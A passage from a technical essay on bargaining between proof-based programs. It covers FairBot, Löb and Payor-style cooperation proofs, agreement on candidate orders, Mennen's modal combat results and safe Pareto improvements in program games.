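3. PA can verify that the search succeeds. It therefore also proves that the agent takes action 1, and so that the agent gets 10.
4. Since PA is consistent, it does not prove that taking action 1 yields 0. The supposition in step 1 is therefore consistent with PA.
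5. So PA together with this supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the combination is inconsistent, and PA proves that the supposition is false.

According to the post, the problem is step 2, the inference from the action back to the successful search that caused it. The inference is valid, but it is not how one would normally work out what would happen if the agent took action 1.

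When the agent's search is limited to proofs of at most n characters, the argument for the misleading conditional "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. The intuitive conditional, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", has no proof within the limit, because the agent would find such a proof and take action 1, and PA would then prove two different payoffs. PA still proves this conditional, but the proof is longer than n characters. It traces the agent's run to show that the agent takes action 2, which makes the "if" clause false.

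A program that compares payoffs therefore cannot avoid spurious proofs by trusting the shortest ones. Negotiating programs can still break ties by choosing the agreement with the shortest proof, but this gives no more reason to expect a good agreement than choosing alphabetically would.

### What a program does when its search fails

With a length limit, a search can fail because the proof does not exist or because it does not fit. In both cases, the program takes its default action. For both FairBot and the generous program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, the size of the limit reverses the outcome against a copy:

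| Program | Limit too small for any proof | Limit large enough |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| Generous program | both cooperate | both defect |

Most people expect the result in the middle column regardless of the limit, because the proof seems to require an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about FairBot, about 95% predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

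A failed search can also expose the generous program to exploitation. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because even the simple proof that DefectBot defects is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. FairBot's limit affects whether it reaches cooperation, but if its proof system is sound, it does not cooperate with a defector at any limit.

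So far, the default in the bargaining game has been to output nothing. Suppose both programs instead default to R, keep the opposed lists (P, Q) and (Q, P), and run unlimited proof searches in PA.

| Row | X, list (P, Q), default R | Y, list (Q, P), default R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Q |
| 1 | Q | P |
| 2 and on | R | R |

The programs get 2 each, whereas they got 0 with the same lists and a default of nothing. They need no stronger theory, because neither has to prove that the other outputs R. Their outputs match because their programmers chose the same default. If only X's default were R, X would output R, Y would output nothing, and the result would be O.

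R is in effect a last candidate that needs no proof. If the limits are too small for any search to succeed, a program with this default outputs R whatever its list contains. Outputting R alone is harmless in this game, because a mismatch gives the same payoff as outputting nothing. In a game where a player loses by doing its part alone, this default would remove the guarantee that makes FairBot safe.

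The same concern comes up in the 2026 discussion about programs designed to exploit unconditional cooperators but cooperate with everyone else. Such a program might prove that its own cooperation would lead to the other's, but run out of time before determining how the other would respond to defection. One design defects unless it finds a proof that the other program would punish defection. Another, called SharkBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that it could defect without being punished. One commenter preferred SharkBot because the first design makes weak provers mistakenly defect against stronger programs.

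### Cooperation proofs without Löb's theorem

The logical argument for cooperation has a shorter form, due to James Payor. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* states it as follows, where □x again means that x is provable:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

When x is "everyone cooperates", the inner part, □x → x, means that if the group's cooperation is provable, the group does cooperate. The condition of the lemma is that a proof of this is enough to make everyone cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post by Critch, proves the lemma in six steps:

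1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true, by ordinary logic.
2. PA can carry out step 1 inside a proof, so □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □x implies x.
5. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
6. From steps 3 and 5, x follows.

Critch counts about 18 lines for the corresponding argument when it starts by proving Löb's theorem. The saving could matter for programs that limit proof length. But Payor's argument is equally short for P, Q and R, and x can stand for "both programs output P" or "both programs output Q". If the programmers write P into both programs, the programs agree on P. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) makes the general point that a strategy based on the lemma requires "a pre-existing definition of 'cooperation'". The bargaining game has three candidates for that definition, and the lemma does not determine which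 one the programs use.

For a program with one candidate, Payor's test may not produce a new program. In the test's two-player form, the program cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, the other program cooperates". *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that this condition is equivalent to the original FairBot's. If the program cooperates, PA can verify the successful search and prove that the program cooperates. This satisfies the "if" clause, so PA can also prove that the other program cooperates.

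This equivalence fails when the program has a list of candidates. Let X have the list (P, Q) and Y the list (Q), and let each test its candidates with the two-player form of Payor's test.

| Row | X, list (P, Q) | Y, list (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Q |
| 1 and on | Q | nothing |

Here X outputs Q alone, whereas with FairBot's test it would also have output nothing. PA cannot prove that X's search for P fails, so it does not prove that X outputs Q. From row 1 on, "if PA proves that X outputs Q, then Y outputs Q" is therefore true only because its "if" clause is false, but it still passes X's test. This mistake does X no harm in the bargaining game, but X would be betrayed in a game where a player is worse off for doing its part alone.

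Critch's version for groups avoids this by testing a joint statement. Each program outputs c if PA proves "if it is provable that we both output c, then we both output c". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it also proves that both output c, so neither program outputs c alone. With this test, X and Y both finish without outputting anything. Two programs whose lists begin with the same candidate still agree on it, so list order has the same effect as before.

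*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) presents five related designs, though its author acknowledges that their core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem. The designs allow proofs of any length, and a comment under the post identifies a version with limited proof length as the next step. In the last design, group members agree on a trusted leader or process, which activates only after verifying that its activation will lead everyone to cooperate. The post's author warns that concentrating the choice this way makes manipulation easier. In the bargaining game, such a process could select P or Q for both programs, but the programs' authors would first have to agree on the process.

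## Can the programs agree on an order first?

A shared order can decide between P and Q, so each program's author has a reason to want their own favourite first. In the discussion of LaVictoire's design, one participant warned that authors would pick orders that favour themselves, and that the programs might then fail to agree on any order. The programs could settle the order first and bargain afterwards, but choosing an order is also a game, because the order affects the payoffs.

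### The game of choosing a list

Suppose both authors accept all three agreements, keep R in third place, and choose only whether to put P or Q first. Stage N uses PA+N, so the programs agree at the first stage where both lists have the same agreement. Each entry below gives X's payoff, then Y's.

| | Y puts P first | Y puts Q first |
|---|---|---|
| X puts P first | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| X puts Q first | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |

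If Y's list starts with P, X's author gets 3 by starting with P and 2 by starting with Q. If Y's list starts with Q, X's author gets 2 either way. Putting P first is therefore weakly dominant for X: it never does worse than putting Q first and sometimes does better. Putting Q first is weakly dominant for Y for the same reason. When both authors make their dominant choices, the lists differ in the first two places and the programs agree on R. Each side gets 2, which is also the minimum that *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* derives for this kind of game.

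Either author could avoid the waste without losing anything. If X's list starts with P, Y's author gets 2 whatever they do, but can give X an extra unit by putting P first. However, Y's author gains nothing by conceding, and if both authors concede, X's list starts with Q, Y's starts with P, and the programs end at R again. If each author tossed a private coin to decide which to put first, the lists would match half the time, and each author would get 2.25 on average.

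Now remove R, so that the lists are (P, Q) or (Q, P) and a mismatch pays nothing.

| | Y puts P first | Y puts Q first |
|---|---|---|
| X puts P first | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| X puts Q first | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The authors play this game even with R on the lists if every search uses only PA, because opposed lists then end at O. Neither choice is dominant any more. Two matching lists are an equilibrium whether they start with P or Q. In a third equilibrium, each author puts their favourite first 60% of the time. The lists then differ 52% of the time, and each side gets 1.2 on average, less than it would get from its less favoured agreement.

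R therefore saves the authors from getting nothing, but it also removes the loss that would have given one of them a reason to yield.

The first table depends on both authors keeping R in third place. If they may use any of the six orders, Y's author can always get 3 by putting Q in the same position as X does and swapping the other two entries, as (R, Q, P) does against (P, Q, R), so that the lists coincide only at Q. X's author can do the same with P against any list of Y's. Since no agreement gives both sides 3, one of the two authors could always gain by changing their list, and no pair of full lists is stable. An author can stop the other from forcing an agreement by omitting it. If X's list omits Q, for example, no arrangement of Y's list can produce Q.

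### Copying the other side's order

A program could adopt the order it finds in the other program instead of fixing its own in advance. This works well against a stubborn program, meaning one with a fixed order. If X's list is fixed at (P, Q, R) and Y copies it, the programs agree on P. Y loses nothing compared with a mismatch that ends at R, and gains 2 compared with one that ends at O. But X's author gets everything they asked for, so an author who expects to face a copier should write a stubborn program.

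Two copiers cannot simply look up each other's order, because neither has one, but they can use proofs as FairBot does. Suppose a copier puts P first if PA proves that the other program puts P first, and otherwise puts Q first. It tests for P-first and has Q-first as its default. Its author could equally well have written the test the other way round. The depth table gives these results:

| X's copier tests for | Y's copier tests for | X settles on | Y settles on |
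|---|---|---|---|
| P first | P first | P first | P first |
| Q first | Q first | Q first | Q first |
| P first | Q first | Q first | P first |
| Q first | P first | P first | Q first |

In the third case, every test succeeds in row 0, so X puts P first and Y puts Q first. Both tests fail from row 1 on, and each program then defaults to the order that the other used in row 0. Two copiers need a further rule about which order to test for, and their programmers disagree about that rule for the same reason they disagreed about the order.

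Even a successful copier may need a stronger theory for the bargaining that follows. Suppose Y's copier tests for P-first and X is stubborn with Q first. Y then settles on Q-first only because its test fails. PA cannot prove that the test fails, so the searches for an agreement have to start in PA+1.

### Predicting the other side's choice

A program could also work out which order the other program will choose and give the best reply to it. But two programs that both do this may have no stable way to play. In *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Alex Mennen proves this for matching pennies, a game in which each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. The programs are deterministic and examine each other only through claims about provability, but the programmers may pick a program at random.

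In the ordinary game, both players can toss a fair coin, and neither can do better by playing differently. In the program version, however one author randomizes over programs, the other has a program that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. The proof uses the depth table.

1. Every such program settles on one action after finitely many rows, whatever its opponent does in each row.
2. Let PerseveranceBot take, in each row, the action that would have won against its opponent's action in the row before. Once the opponent settles, PerseveranceBot wins in every later row.
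3. PerseveranceBot is not an allowed program, because it always looks at the latest row. But for any finite set of opponents, there is a row by which all these matches have settled. A version of PerseveranceBot that stops updating after that row is allowed, and it beats every opponent in the set.
4. There are only countably many allowed programs. Any lottery over them therefore puts almost all of its probability on some finite set, and one program beats that whole set.

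In an equilibrium, each author would have to win almost always, which is impossible. So there is no equilibrium, even when the authors randomise.

Mennen's argument carries over to the game with all six orders, though Mennen does not apply it to lists. Suppose each program outputs an order after examining the other through provability claims, and the first coincidence between the two orders fixes the agreement. Whichever order Y's program outputs, some reply leads to P. A version of PerseveranceBot that gives this reply gets P against any finite set of programs, so X's author can secure an average payoff as close to 3 as they like against any lottery. Y's author can do the same with Q. An equilibrium would therefore have to give both sides 3, but their payoffs add up to only 5 under either P or Q, so there is no equilibrium.

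The first table shows that authors who must keep R third have stable choices, so reasoning about the opponent can succeed. It fails when each side can turn any choice by the other to its own advantage.

Mennen proposes a remedy in which the programs themselves output probabilities. An equilibrium then always exists, because each program can ignore the other and play its part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. For the two lists without R, each program could put its own favourite first 60% of the time and get 1.2, but the programs would gain nothing from reading each other's code. Mennen leaves open whether every game of this kind has a Pareto optimal equilibrium.

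### Making a coin from two source files

The authors would do better if both programs used the same randomly chosen order. Mennen shows that programs can coordinate in this way without a shared source of randomness. One author picks a combination of actions at random and submits a program that will do its own part. In the first few rows of the depth table, which do not affect what the program finally does, its actions encode the other program's part. The other program decodes them and does that part. Two rows are enough if the other program has four possible outputs.

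In the bargaining game, X's author could toss a coin between P and Q and encode the result for Y, giving each side 2.5 on average. But Y cannot check that X's author tossed a coin. X's author could instead always encode P and get 3, and Y's program would then be a copier facing a stubborn opponent.

To prevent this, both authors can contribute to the toss. Each puts a random bit, 0 or 1, in a marked place in their source code. If the bits are equal, both programs try for P, and if they differ, both try for Q. As long as one bit is a fair toss made independently of the other, P and Q are equally likely, so the other author can't bias the result. Each program can also be written to accept only R if the other ignores the procedure. An author whose program ignores it then gets at most 2, while two programs that follow it get 2.5 each on average, so following it is an equilibrium.

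Mennen uses the same idea of matching and differing choices in a harsher game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. The best average for both is 5, which they get if chance decides who exploits whom. Mennen constructs an equilibrium that achieves this average, in which each author picks one of two families of programs and whether their choices match determines which program exploits the other.

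In that game, the exploited side would get more by defecting, so each program also checks that its opponent lets suitable simpler programs exploit it. Those programs run similar checks, and so on. Mennen proves that no finite depth of checking is enough. If there were a deepest program in use, the other author could submit a program that recognised it and defected against it alone. In equilibrium, the authors have to draw their programs at random from infinite families, with deeper programs less and less likely.

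The bargaining game doesn't need these layers of checks because the side that loses the toss still gets 2 and gains nothing by backing out. Mennen was unsure how to interpret equilibria of unlimited depth. A commenter under the post thought the whole framework was "increasingly deprecated" compared with work on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

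With three or more players, two who would do better under a different agreement can also make one with each other. In Mennen's example, three pirates divide ten gold coins, and any two who propose the same division put it into effect. Whatever the three do, some pair could both gain by agreeing to take the third pirate's share.

### Drawing orders from two bags

In the first proposal in the discussion of LaVictoire's design, which uses no coin, each programmer makes a private collection, or bag, of orders that the other side might also think of. At stage 1, each program draws an order from its bag and searches in PA+1 for a proof that both will use it. If that fails, the program puts the order back, draws again and searches in PA+2, and so on. Once the programs agree on an order at stage n, they go through its outcomes starting in PA+n+1, skipping any that are unacceptable to them.

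The programs are deterministic, so an author has to write the draws into the source code or generate them from a fixed seed. Each program then has a long list of orders, and both programs use the order at the first stage where the two lists match.

If each bag holds the same two orders in equal numbers, the chance of a match is one half at each stage, and the chance of at least one match within five stages is about 97%. Larger bags take longer. If each holds ten orders and they share only one, the chance per stage is 1 in 100, and the programs need 69 stages for an even chance of a match. The chance of failure falls exponentially but slowly, as the proposer acknowledged, and it doesn't fall if the bags have no orders in common.

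The proposer had in mind Schelling points, or focal points, as a way for two strangers to choose the same order. These are options that people choose because they expect others to choose them too. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* uses the term "label-based focal points" for equilibria that players select by the names or markings of the options. Most experiments vary these labels because players are unlikely to prefer one label for its own sake, whereas they may choose certain payoffs because they like equality or efficiency. The economist Thomas Schelling also recognised focal points that come from precedent, such as an earlier agreement. The payoffs are symmetric between P and Q, so an order that puts one before the other has to come from a label, a precedent or something similar. Alphabetical order is an obvious candidate, and it favours X.

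An author can also fill a bag unfairly. If 90% of X's draws put P first and half of Y's do, the first match is nine times as likely to be on P-first as on Q-first. Y's author can restore even odds by putting Q first in 90% of Y's draws, but this lowers the chance of a match per stage from 50% to 18%. If X's bag contains only P-first orders and Y's contains only Q-first orders, the programs never match.

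The proposer assumed that a separate change, such as Taylor's stricter acceptance rule, had already removed this temptation.

Another participant asked whether this was any better than having both programs choose a random order in one step. The proposer replied that the two sides would also need to interpret the dice in the same way. The two-bit coin has this problem too. If X's program takes equal bits to mean P and Y's takes them to mean Q, the programs never try for the same agreement. But as long as the bits are fair, neither author has a reason to prefer one meaning to the other, whereas they do have reasons to prefer one order to another. The two-bags method doesn't require a shared interpretation of dice, but the authors must still share the two-phase procedure, the numbering of the stages, the names of the outcomes and at least one order.

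### A shared scale of payoff products

The proposal in which each program names an amount for its own side replaces the order over outcomes with a decreasing sequence of payoff products, where each product is X's payoff multiplied by Y's. The product treats the two sides alike, so the sequence does not put P ahead of Q.

The discussion uses an example with the products 6, 4 and 0. Each author turns each product into the division they consider fair. X's author thinks P is fair, so X's divisions are (3, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0). Y's author thinks Q is fair, so Y's divisions are (2, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 0). The players can use lotteries between P, Q and no agreement.

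In the first phase, the programs try to get more than their fair amounts. With three products in the sequence, each program multiplies its fair amount by 3/1, then 3/2, then 3/3. In the second phase, the programs go down the sequence of products. At each stage, a program makes its claim if it can prove that the other side's claim does not exceed what its author considers fair and that the two claims are feasible together.

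| Theory | Claim by each program | Source of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | 9 | 3/1 of the fair amount | not feasible |
| PA+2 | 4.5 | 3/2 of the fair amount | not feasible |
| PA+3 | 3 | 3/3 of the fair amount | fails, because both claim 3 |
| PA+4 | 3 | fair division of product 6 | fails for the same reason |
| PA+5 | 2 | fair division of product 4 | both claim 2 |

In PA+5, each program's claim of 2 satisfies the other's test. The two searches support each other as they do between two FairBots, and the programs settle on (2, 2).

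The first phase matters when both authors are generous and think their own side is due only 2. With three products, the programs claim 6, 3 and finally 2, so they get none of the surplus. With five products, they claim 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, and they can both get 5/2. Four products would give them only 2 each, and six would give them 2.4. The agreement approaches the Pareto frontier as the sequence gets longer, but a slightly longer sequence can do worse.

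The values in the sequence matter too. Suppose the sequence is 6, 3, 0, and each author keeps capping the other side at 2. For product 3, X's author considers (1.5, 2) fair and Y's considers (2, 1.5) fair. Each program claims 1.5 for its own side, so both sides get half a unit less than they would if the sequence included 4.

If the programs use different sequences, they may not agree at all. Suppose X keeps the sequence 6, 4, 0 and Y uses the finer sequence 6, 5, 4, 0. X lowers its claim to 2 in PA+5, while Y is still claiming 3. X's search fails, and X has no positive products left by the time Y lowers its claim to 2. Both programs end with nothing, although each sequence contains the product they needed.

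The proposer suggested spacing the products evenly, so that the authors would need to agree only on the largest product and the number of steps. Both authors benefit from a scale fine enough to reach the frontier, so they have less to disagree about than when choosing an order. They can still gain by misstating what they think is fair. If Y's author thinks P is fair, X's author gets 3 by claiming that P is fair and 2.5 by claiming that Q is. If Y's author thinks Q is fair, X's author gets 2 either way. Claiming that their own favourite is fair is therefore weakly dominant for each author, as it was in the game of choosing a list. If both do it, they get 2 each.

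The proposer also described a simpler method, in which the programmers tell each other beforehand which outcomes they consider fair. Each program can then calculate which of the outcomes everyone considers fair has the largest product, and claim its part after a single successful search in PA. Another participant objected that this required too much prior coordination, and wanted everything the programs shared to come from their environment, regardless of which programs were negotiating. A natural order over outcomes or a natural set of products might be a Schelling point, but exact knowledge of the other side's views on fairness looked like "an infinite pre-exchange of information". By the same standard, shared random bits were acceptable, because the environment could supply them.

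### Random lists weighted by preference

A later proposal in the same discussion, which grew out of a conversation with Alex Mennen, aims to avoid prior coordination "in some sense". Each author builds a long list by drawing outcomes at random from those they accept. The chance of drawing an outcome is proportional to

> exp(K × own utility)

where K is a positive number that sets how strongly the author favours high payoffs. Once the authors have made their draws, these are ordinary candidate lists with stage N in PA+N, so the agreement again comes from the first coincidence.

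The chance that both lists have a given outcome at the same stage is proportional to exp(X's K × X's utility + Y's K × Y's utility). Outcomes that are good for both sides therefore tend to come up together first. If both K values are large and the lists are long enough, the programs very probably agree on an outcome near the best one that both accept.

Suppose only P and Q are available, both authors accept either one, and both use the same K. X draws P with probability 1/(1 + exp(−K)), and Y draws Q with the same probability. The lists match when exactly one of the draws goes against its author's preference.

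| K | Chance of a match per stage | Stages for a 95% chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 224 |

By symmetry, a match is equally likely to be on P or Q, so two programs with equal K and long lists get about 2.5 each without a shared coin.

If the authors use different values of K, the odds of P over Q are exp(K_X − K_Y). With K_X = 3 and K_Y = 2, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and X's expected payoff is about 2.73. A larger K makes an author's list steeper, which gives that author a larger share of the matches but makes matches rarer. Suppose the lists have 100 stages, the default is worth nothing to either author, and each author chooses between K = 2 and K = 5.

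| | Y uses K = 2 | Y uses K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| X uses K = 2 | 2.50, 2.50 | 2.05, 2.95 |
| X uses K = 5 | 2.95, 2.05 | 1.84, 1.84 |

Each author does best when their own list is steep and the other's is flat. If both lists are steep, the programs go through all 100 stages without a match about a quarter of the time. Within this table, the two equilibria in which neither author randomises each pair a steep list with a flat one, so the authors are again in conflict over who should use the flat one.

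Even the condition of equal K depends on a convention, because utilities have no natural unit. If X's author doubles the numbers that represent the same preferences, a K of 2 has the effect of a K of 4. If Y keeps K = 2 and the original numbers, the odds of P over Q rise from even to about 7.4 to 1. X's and Y's authors can divide the matches evenly only if they share a way to compare the two sides' utilities.

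The method also takes much longer when the authors disagree about fairness. Suppose X accepts P, R and O, and Y accepts Q, R and O. At K = 2, the programs are about 3,000 times as likely to match on R as on O, as intended. But most of X's draws are P and most of Y's are Q, so the chance of a match is only about 1.4% per stage, and it takes about 210 stages to reach a 95% chance of a match. At K = 5, it takes about 67,000 stages. At K = 0, the programs match much sooner, but half the matches are on O.

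The programs must still number their stages in the same way, and the lists must meet the injectivity condition. The proposer suggested a more general test for programs that do not consider the same pairs of actions. A program would look for a proof that its action will give it at least the utility it expects from the outcome it has drawn. In the discussion of *A closer look at modal bargaining agents*, a commenter suggested using timing to ensure injectivity. A program would act at stage n only if the payoff bound it was testing first became provable at that stage. The commenter had not yet tried this with software for evaluating such programs.

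### Agreeing on how to agree

The authors could treat the methods themselves as candidates. Suppose there are three: use an order with P first, use an order with Q first, or use the two-bit coin. X's author lists P-first, then the coin, then Q-first. Y's author lists Q-first, then the coin, then P-first. The coin is second in both lists, so it is where they match, and each side gets an average of 2.5, half a unit more than with R as the only meeting point.

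But this list of methods has the same weakness as a full list of agreements. If Y's author expects X's list, they can submit the coin, then P-first, then Q-first. The two lists now coincide only at Q-first, and Y gets 3. X's author can reply in the same way, and no pair of full lists is stable. Adding another level of lists to choose between methods would only give the authors more positions to exploit.

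Shorter lists help here too. If X's author lists only P-first and the coin, and Y's author lists only Q-first and the coin, neither author can get more than 2.5 against the other's list, so the pair is an equilibrium. Two programs that list only P-first are also an equilibrium, as are two that list only Q-first. An author who hopes for one of these may leave out the coin. If X's author lists only P-first while Y's author lists Q-first and the coin, the programs have no method in common and end at O.

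## How much shared convention remains, and what a mismatch costs

Each way of choosing between P and Q so far has relied on something the two authors share, such as an order, a test for copying an order, or a way to read a coin. This suggests the objection that a search order may never remove the need for a convention, but only move it from the agreement to the list, and then from the list to the method for choosing a list.

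### Mirror-image programs cannot choose P or Q

The best argument for this objection assumes that the programs are symmetric, as the payoffs are. Exchanging the players' names swaps P and Q and leaves the game unchanged. Suppose the exchange also turns each program into the other, as it does, for example, when both authors submit "try my favourite, then the other side's favourite, then R".

1. Suppose two mirror-image programs that use no randomness agree on P.
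2. Exchange the names. The programs now agree on Q, because P has become Q.
3. The exchange turned each program into the other and also exchanged the players, so X and Y are still running the programs they started with.
4. The same pair of programs therefore agrees on both P and Q, which is impossible.

Mirror-image programs can only reach R or fail to agree. This matches the earlier tables, where (P, Q, R) against (Q, P, R) led to R and (P, Q) against (Q, P) led to O. The argument does not depend on how the programs reach their decisions, so a stronger theory or a longer search would not help.

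Two programs can have identical text without being mirror images of each other. If both have the list (P, Q, R), exchanging the names gives (Q, P, R), which neither program has. The shared list puts P first, which breaks the symmetry in X's favour.

Randomness weakens the conclusion, because symmetry then requires only that P and Q be equally likely. The two-bit coin makes them equally likely, as long as both programs read the bits the same way.

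Symmetric payoffs do not guarantee an even-handed result either. As *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out, each side may expect the other to give way, and then they do not reach the division that looks natural to an outsider.

Negotiating programs still need a shared convention when payoffs are lopsided. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein et al., 2021) discusses a repeated game with two possible agreements, paying (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first has the higher total, and the second is better for the worse-off player. The Nash bargaining solution is to alternate between them, for an average of (3, 1.5). The payoffs single out an agreement only if both sides use the same rule for comparing agreements.

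A participant in an early forum discussion of cooperation through Löb's theorem raised this objection, complaining that others were carrying old ideas over from enforcement by comparing source text to enforcement by searching for proofs, and hoping that fairness would emerge in the process. "Fairness and enforcement are orthogonal issues," the participant wrote. A program that played every game well against its own copy would define a fair outcome for every game, which seemed too much to hope for.

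The discussion also raised the possibility that some games have no answer because they leave out the facts that settle real bargains. In a standard model where two sides take turns making offers, for example, the division depends on how impatient each side is, so a description that omits their impatience is not enough to determine the division.

### How far the convention can shrink

Even if the symmetry argument is right, the convention can shrink when it moves. In the bargaining game, the four outcomes can be ordered in 24 ways, but only 2 of these respect levels, the rule that puts outcomes nearer the Pareto frontier first. The choice between those 2 orders makes no difference when a single best outcome is acceptable to both sides, as it was in three of the four combinations of views about fairness.

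As games get larger, more orders respect levels, but they make up a rapidly shrinking share of all possible orders. Suppose there are three deals on the frontier and no two of them give the same player the same payoff. LaVictoire's grid then has seven outcomes and 5,040 possible orders, of which 12 respect levels. With four such deals, the grid has eleven outcomes and nearly 40 million possible orders, of which 288 respect levels.

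FairBots can cooperate across programming languages, so proof-based programs need to share much less than CliqueBots do. In the bargaining game, the programmers have to agree only on whether P comes before Q and on some technical details.

### What else has to match

These details are the candidates, their names, the stage numbering, the theory used at each stage and the default. Each row below changes one of them in Y's program, starting from the earlier case where each author thinks their own favourite is fair and the shared order is P, Q, R, O. In that case, Y's program searches for Q at stage 2, and the programs agree on R at stage 3. The result in each row follows from the depth-table rule.

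| Detail | Change to Y's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | leaves out R, since P and Q look like better deals | O |
| Names | writes "r" instead of "R" | O |
| Stage numbers | searches for Q at stage 3 and R at stage 4 | O |
| Theory | makes every search in PA | O |
| Default | outputs Q instead of nothing when every search fails | R |

An off-by-one error could cause the change in stage numbers. X gives up on R in row 4, just as Y starts to output it. If Y's stage numbers were one too low instead, the programs would still agree on R.

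The different default does no harm here because the search for R succeeds first.

The theories can differ somewhat, as they can for two FairBots, but they must still gain strength in step from stage to stage.

A misunderstood name can also lead to an agreement that one author did not want. Suppose Y's author mixes up what P and Q stand for. Y's program then accepts P and R, and the programs agree on P. Y gets 2 instead of the 3 its author expected. Every proof is still correct, because the proofs establish which letter each program outputs, and the author's mistake was about what the letter stood for.

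The programs' authors have little reason to fight over most of these details. For example, neither side gains if both programs count from 1 instead of 0.

Most of the details also nearly meet LaVictoire's stricter demand that the programs find everything they share in their environment. The rules of the game specify the names of the outcomes and what happens without an agreement, and a program can compute the grid of candidates from the payoffs. PA is a textbook theory, and 1 is a natural place to start counting, so strangers might well choose both.

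The order of P and Q is harder to infer from the environment. Alphabetical order favours X, but if Y made the opening offer, Y's author could argue that the side that opens should come first. The environment may contain several such cues, and each author has a reason to prefer those that favour their own side.

### What happened to trained agents

In four of the five rows above, each side loses the agreement's entire value after a small mismatch. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues found similar failures among learning agents playing the repeated game, where the agreements were worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) and a mismatch was worth nothing.

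Some of their agents learned to cooperate according to a chosen standard and to punish a partner that departed from it. One standard was the total payoff, and the other penalised inequality. The table gives average payoffs over 40 runs in which the two agents came from separate training runs.

| Standards used in training | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both use total payoff | 3.87 | 0.97 |
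| Both penalise inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One uses each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In another experiment, the agents used a learning method that takes account of how the partner learns. Nobody gave them different standards, but each training run settled on its own pattern of cooperation, and these patterns often clashed. Partners from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, compared with 1.30 and 0.70 for partners from different runs.

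Stastny and colleagues also tried letting each agent announce which standards it would accept, then choosing at random among the standards both had announced. Two fully flexible agents averaged payoffs of 3 and 1.5. But the first player could get 4 against a flexible partner by announcing only the total-payoff standard, so flexibility protected agents from a mismatch but let a partner exploit them. These were small agents in a very simple game, and the results are mainly of historical interest and do not show how often current systems would fail this way.

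### Making failure cheaper

Authors who cannot agree on who should get the better deal may still agree to make failure less harmful. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone choosing which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. Each game may have several equilibria, so it may be impossible to predict what they will do. Even without a prediction, the second game is the better choice if one can show that, whatever they would do in the first, they would do something at least as good for both of them in the second. The second game is then called a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the first, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022.

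Comparing the games requires an assumption about how play in one relates to play in the other. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. Specifically, if relabelling the actions turns one game into the other, and neither game has an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the opponent does, then some such relabelling also turns the outcome of the first game into the outcome of the second.

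For example, suppose each side in the bargaining game had to pay a fee of 1 whatever happened. The payoffs would be (2, 1) under P, (1, 2) under Q, and (-1, -1) if the sides failed to agree. Removing the fee adds 1 to every payoff and leaves the strategic problem unchanged. X's author may expect P and Y's author may expect Q, but both can agree to remove the fee.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, stress that this avoids an obstacle. Even players who can make binding joint commitments may fail to agree on particular payoffs if they disagree about what would happen otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct improvements from "token games", in which moves are only talk until the players commit to real actions that depend on the result. They also give efficient algorithms for finding the best improvements of this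 type. In randomly generated games, their methods made such improvements possible substantially more often than earlier methods did.

If "the same structure" means that each player's payoffs can differ only by a change of unit and zero point, the bargaining game without the fee allows no improvement of this strict type. P and Q are already on the Pareto frontier, so their payoffs have to stay at (3, 2) and (2, 3). Keeping both payoffs the same for each player fixes that player's unit and zero point, so the payoff for failing to agree has to stay at 0.

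DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a broader definition that does allow an improvement here. They change the programs instead of the game. A change is an SPI if, whatever programs the authors started with, the changed programs never leave anyone worse off and sometimes leave someone better off. They achieve this by adding a renegotiation step to each author's original program:

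```
if the other program also has a renegotiation step:
    work out what our two original programs would do
    if we both replace that result with the same improvement:
        do my part of the improvement
    otherwise:
        do my part of the original result
otherwise:
    run my original program
```

Suppose X's original program always outputs P and Y's always outputs Q. If both renegotiation steps replace O with R, each side gets 2 instead of 0. X's author can still insist on P, because a partner whose original program accepts P never triggers the renegotiation.

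But if X's step replaces O with P and Y's replaces it with Q, the steps do not match and the result is still O. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It repeats the original bargaining problem within the procedure meant to soften it.

### A floor under both payoffs

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the original result, and a shared rule, the selection function, picks an outcome from the overlap. The rule never picks an outcome if another in the overlap would be better for one side and no worse for the other. If the sets do not overlap, the original result stands.

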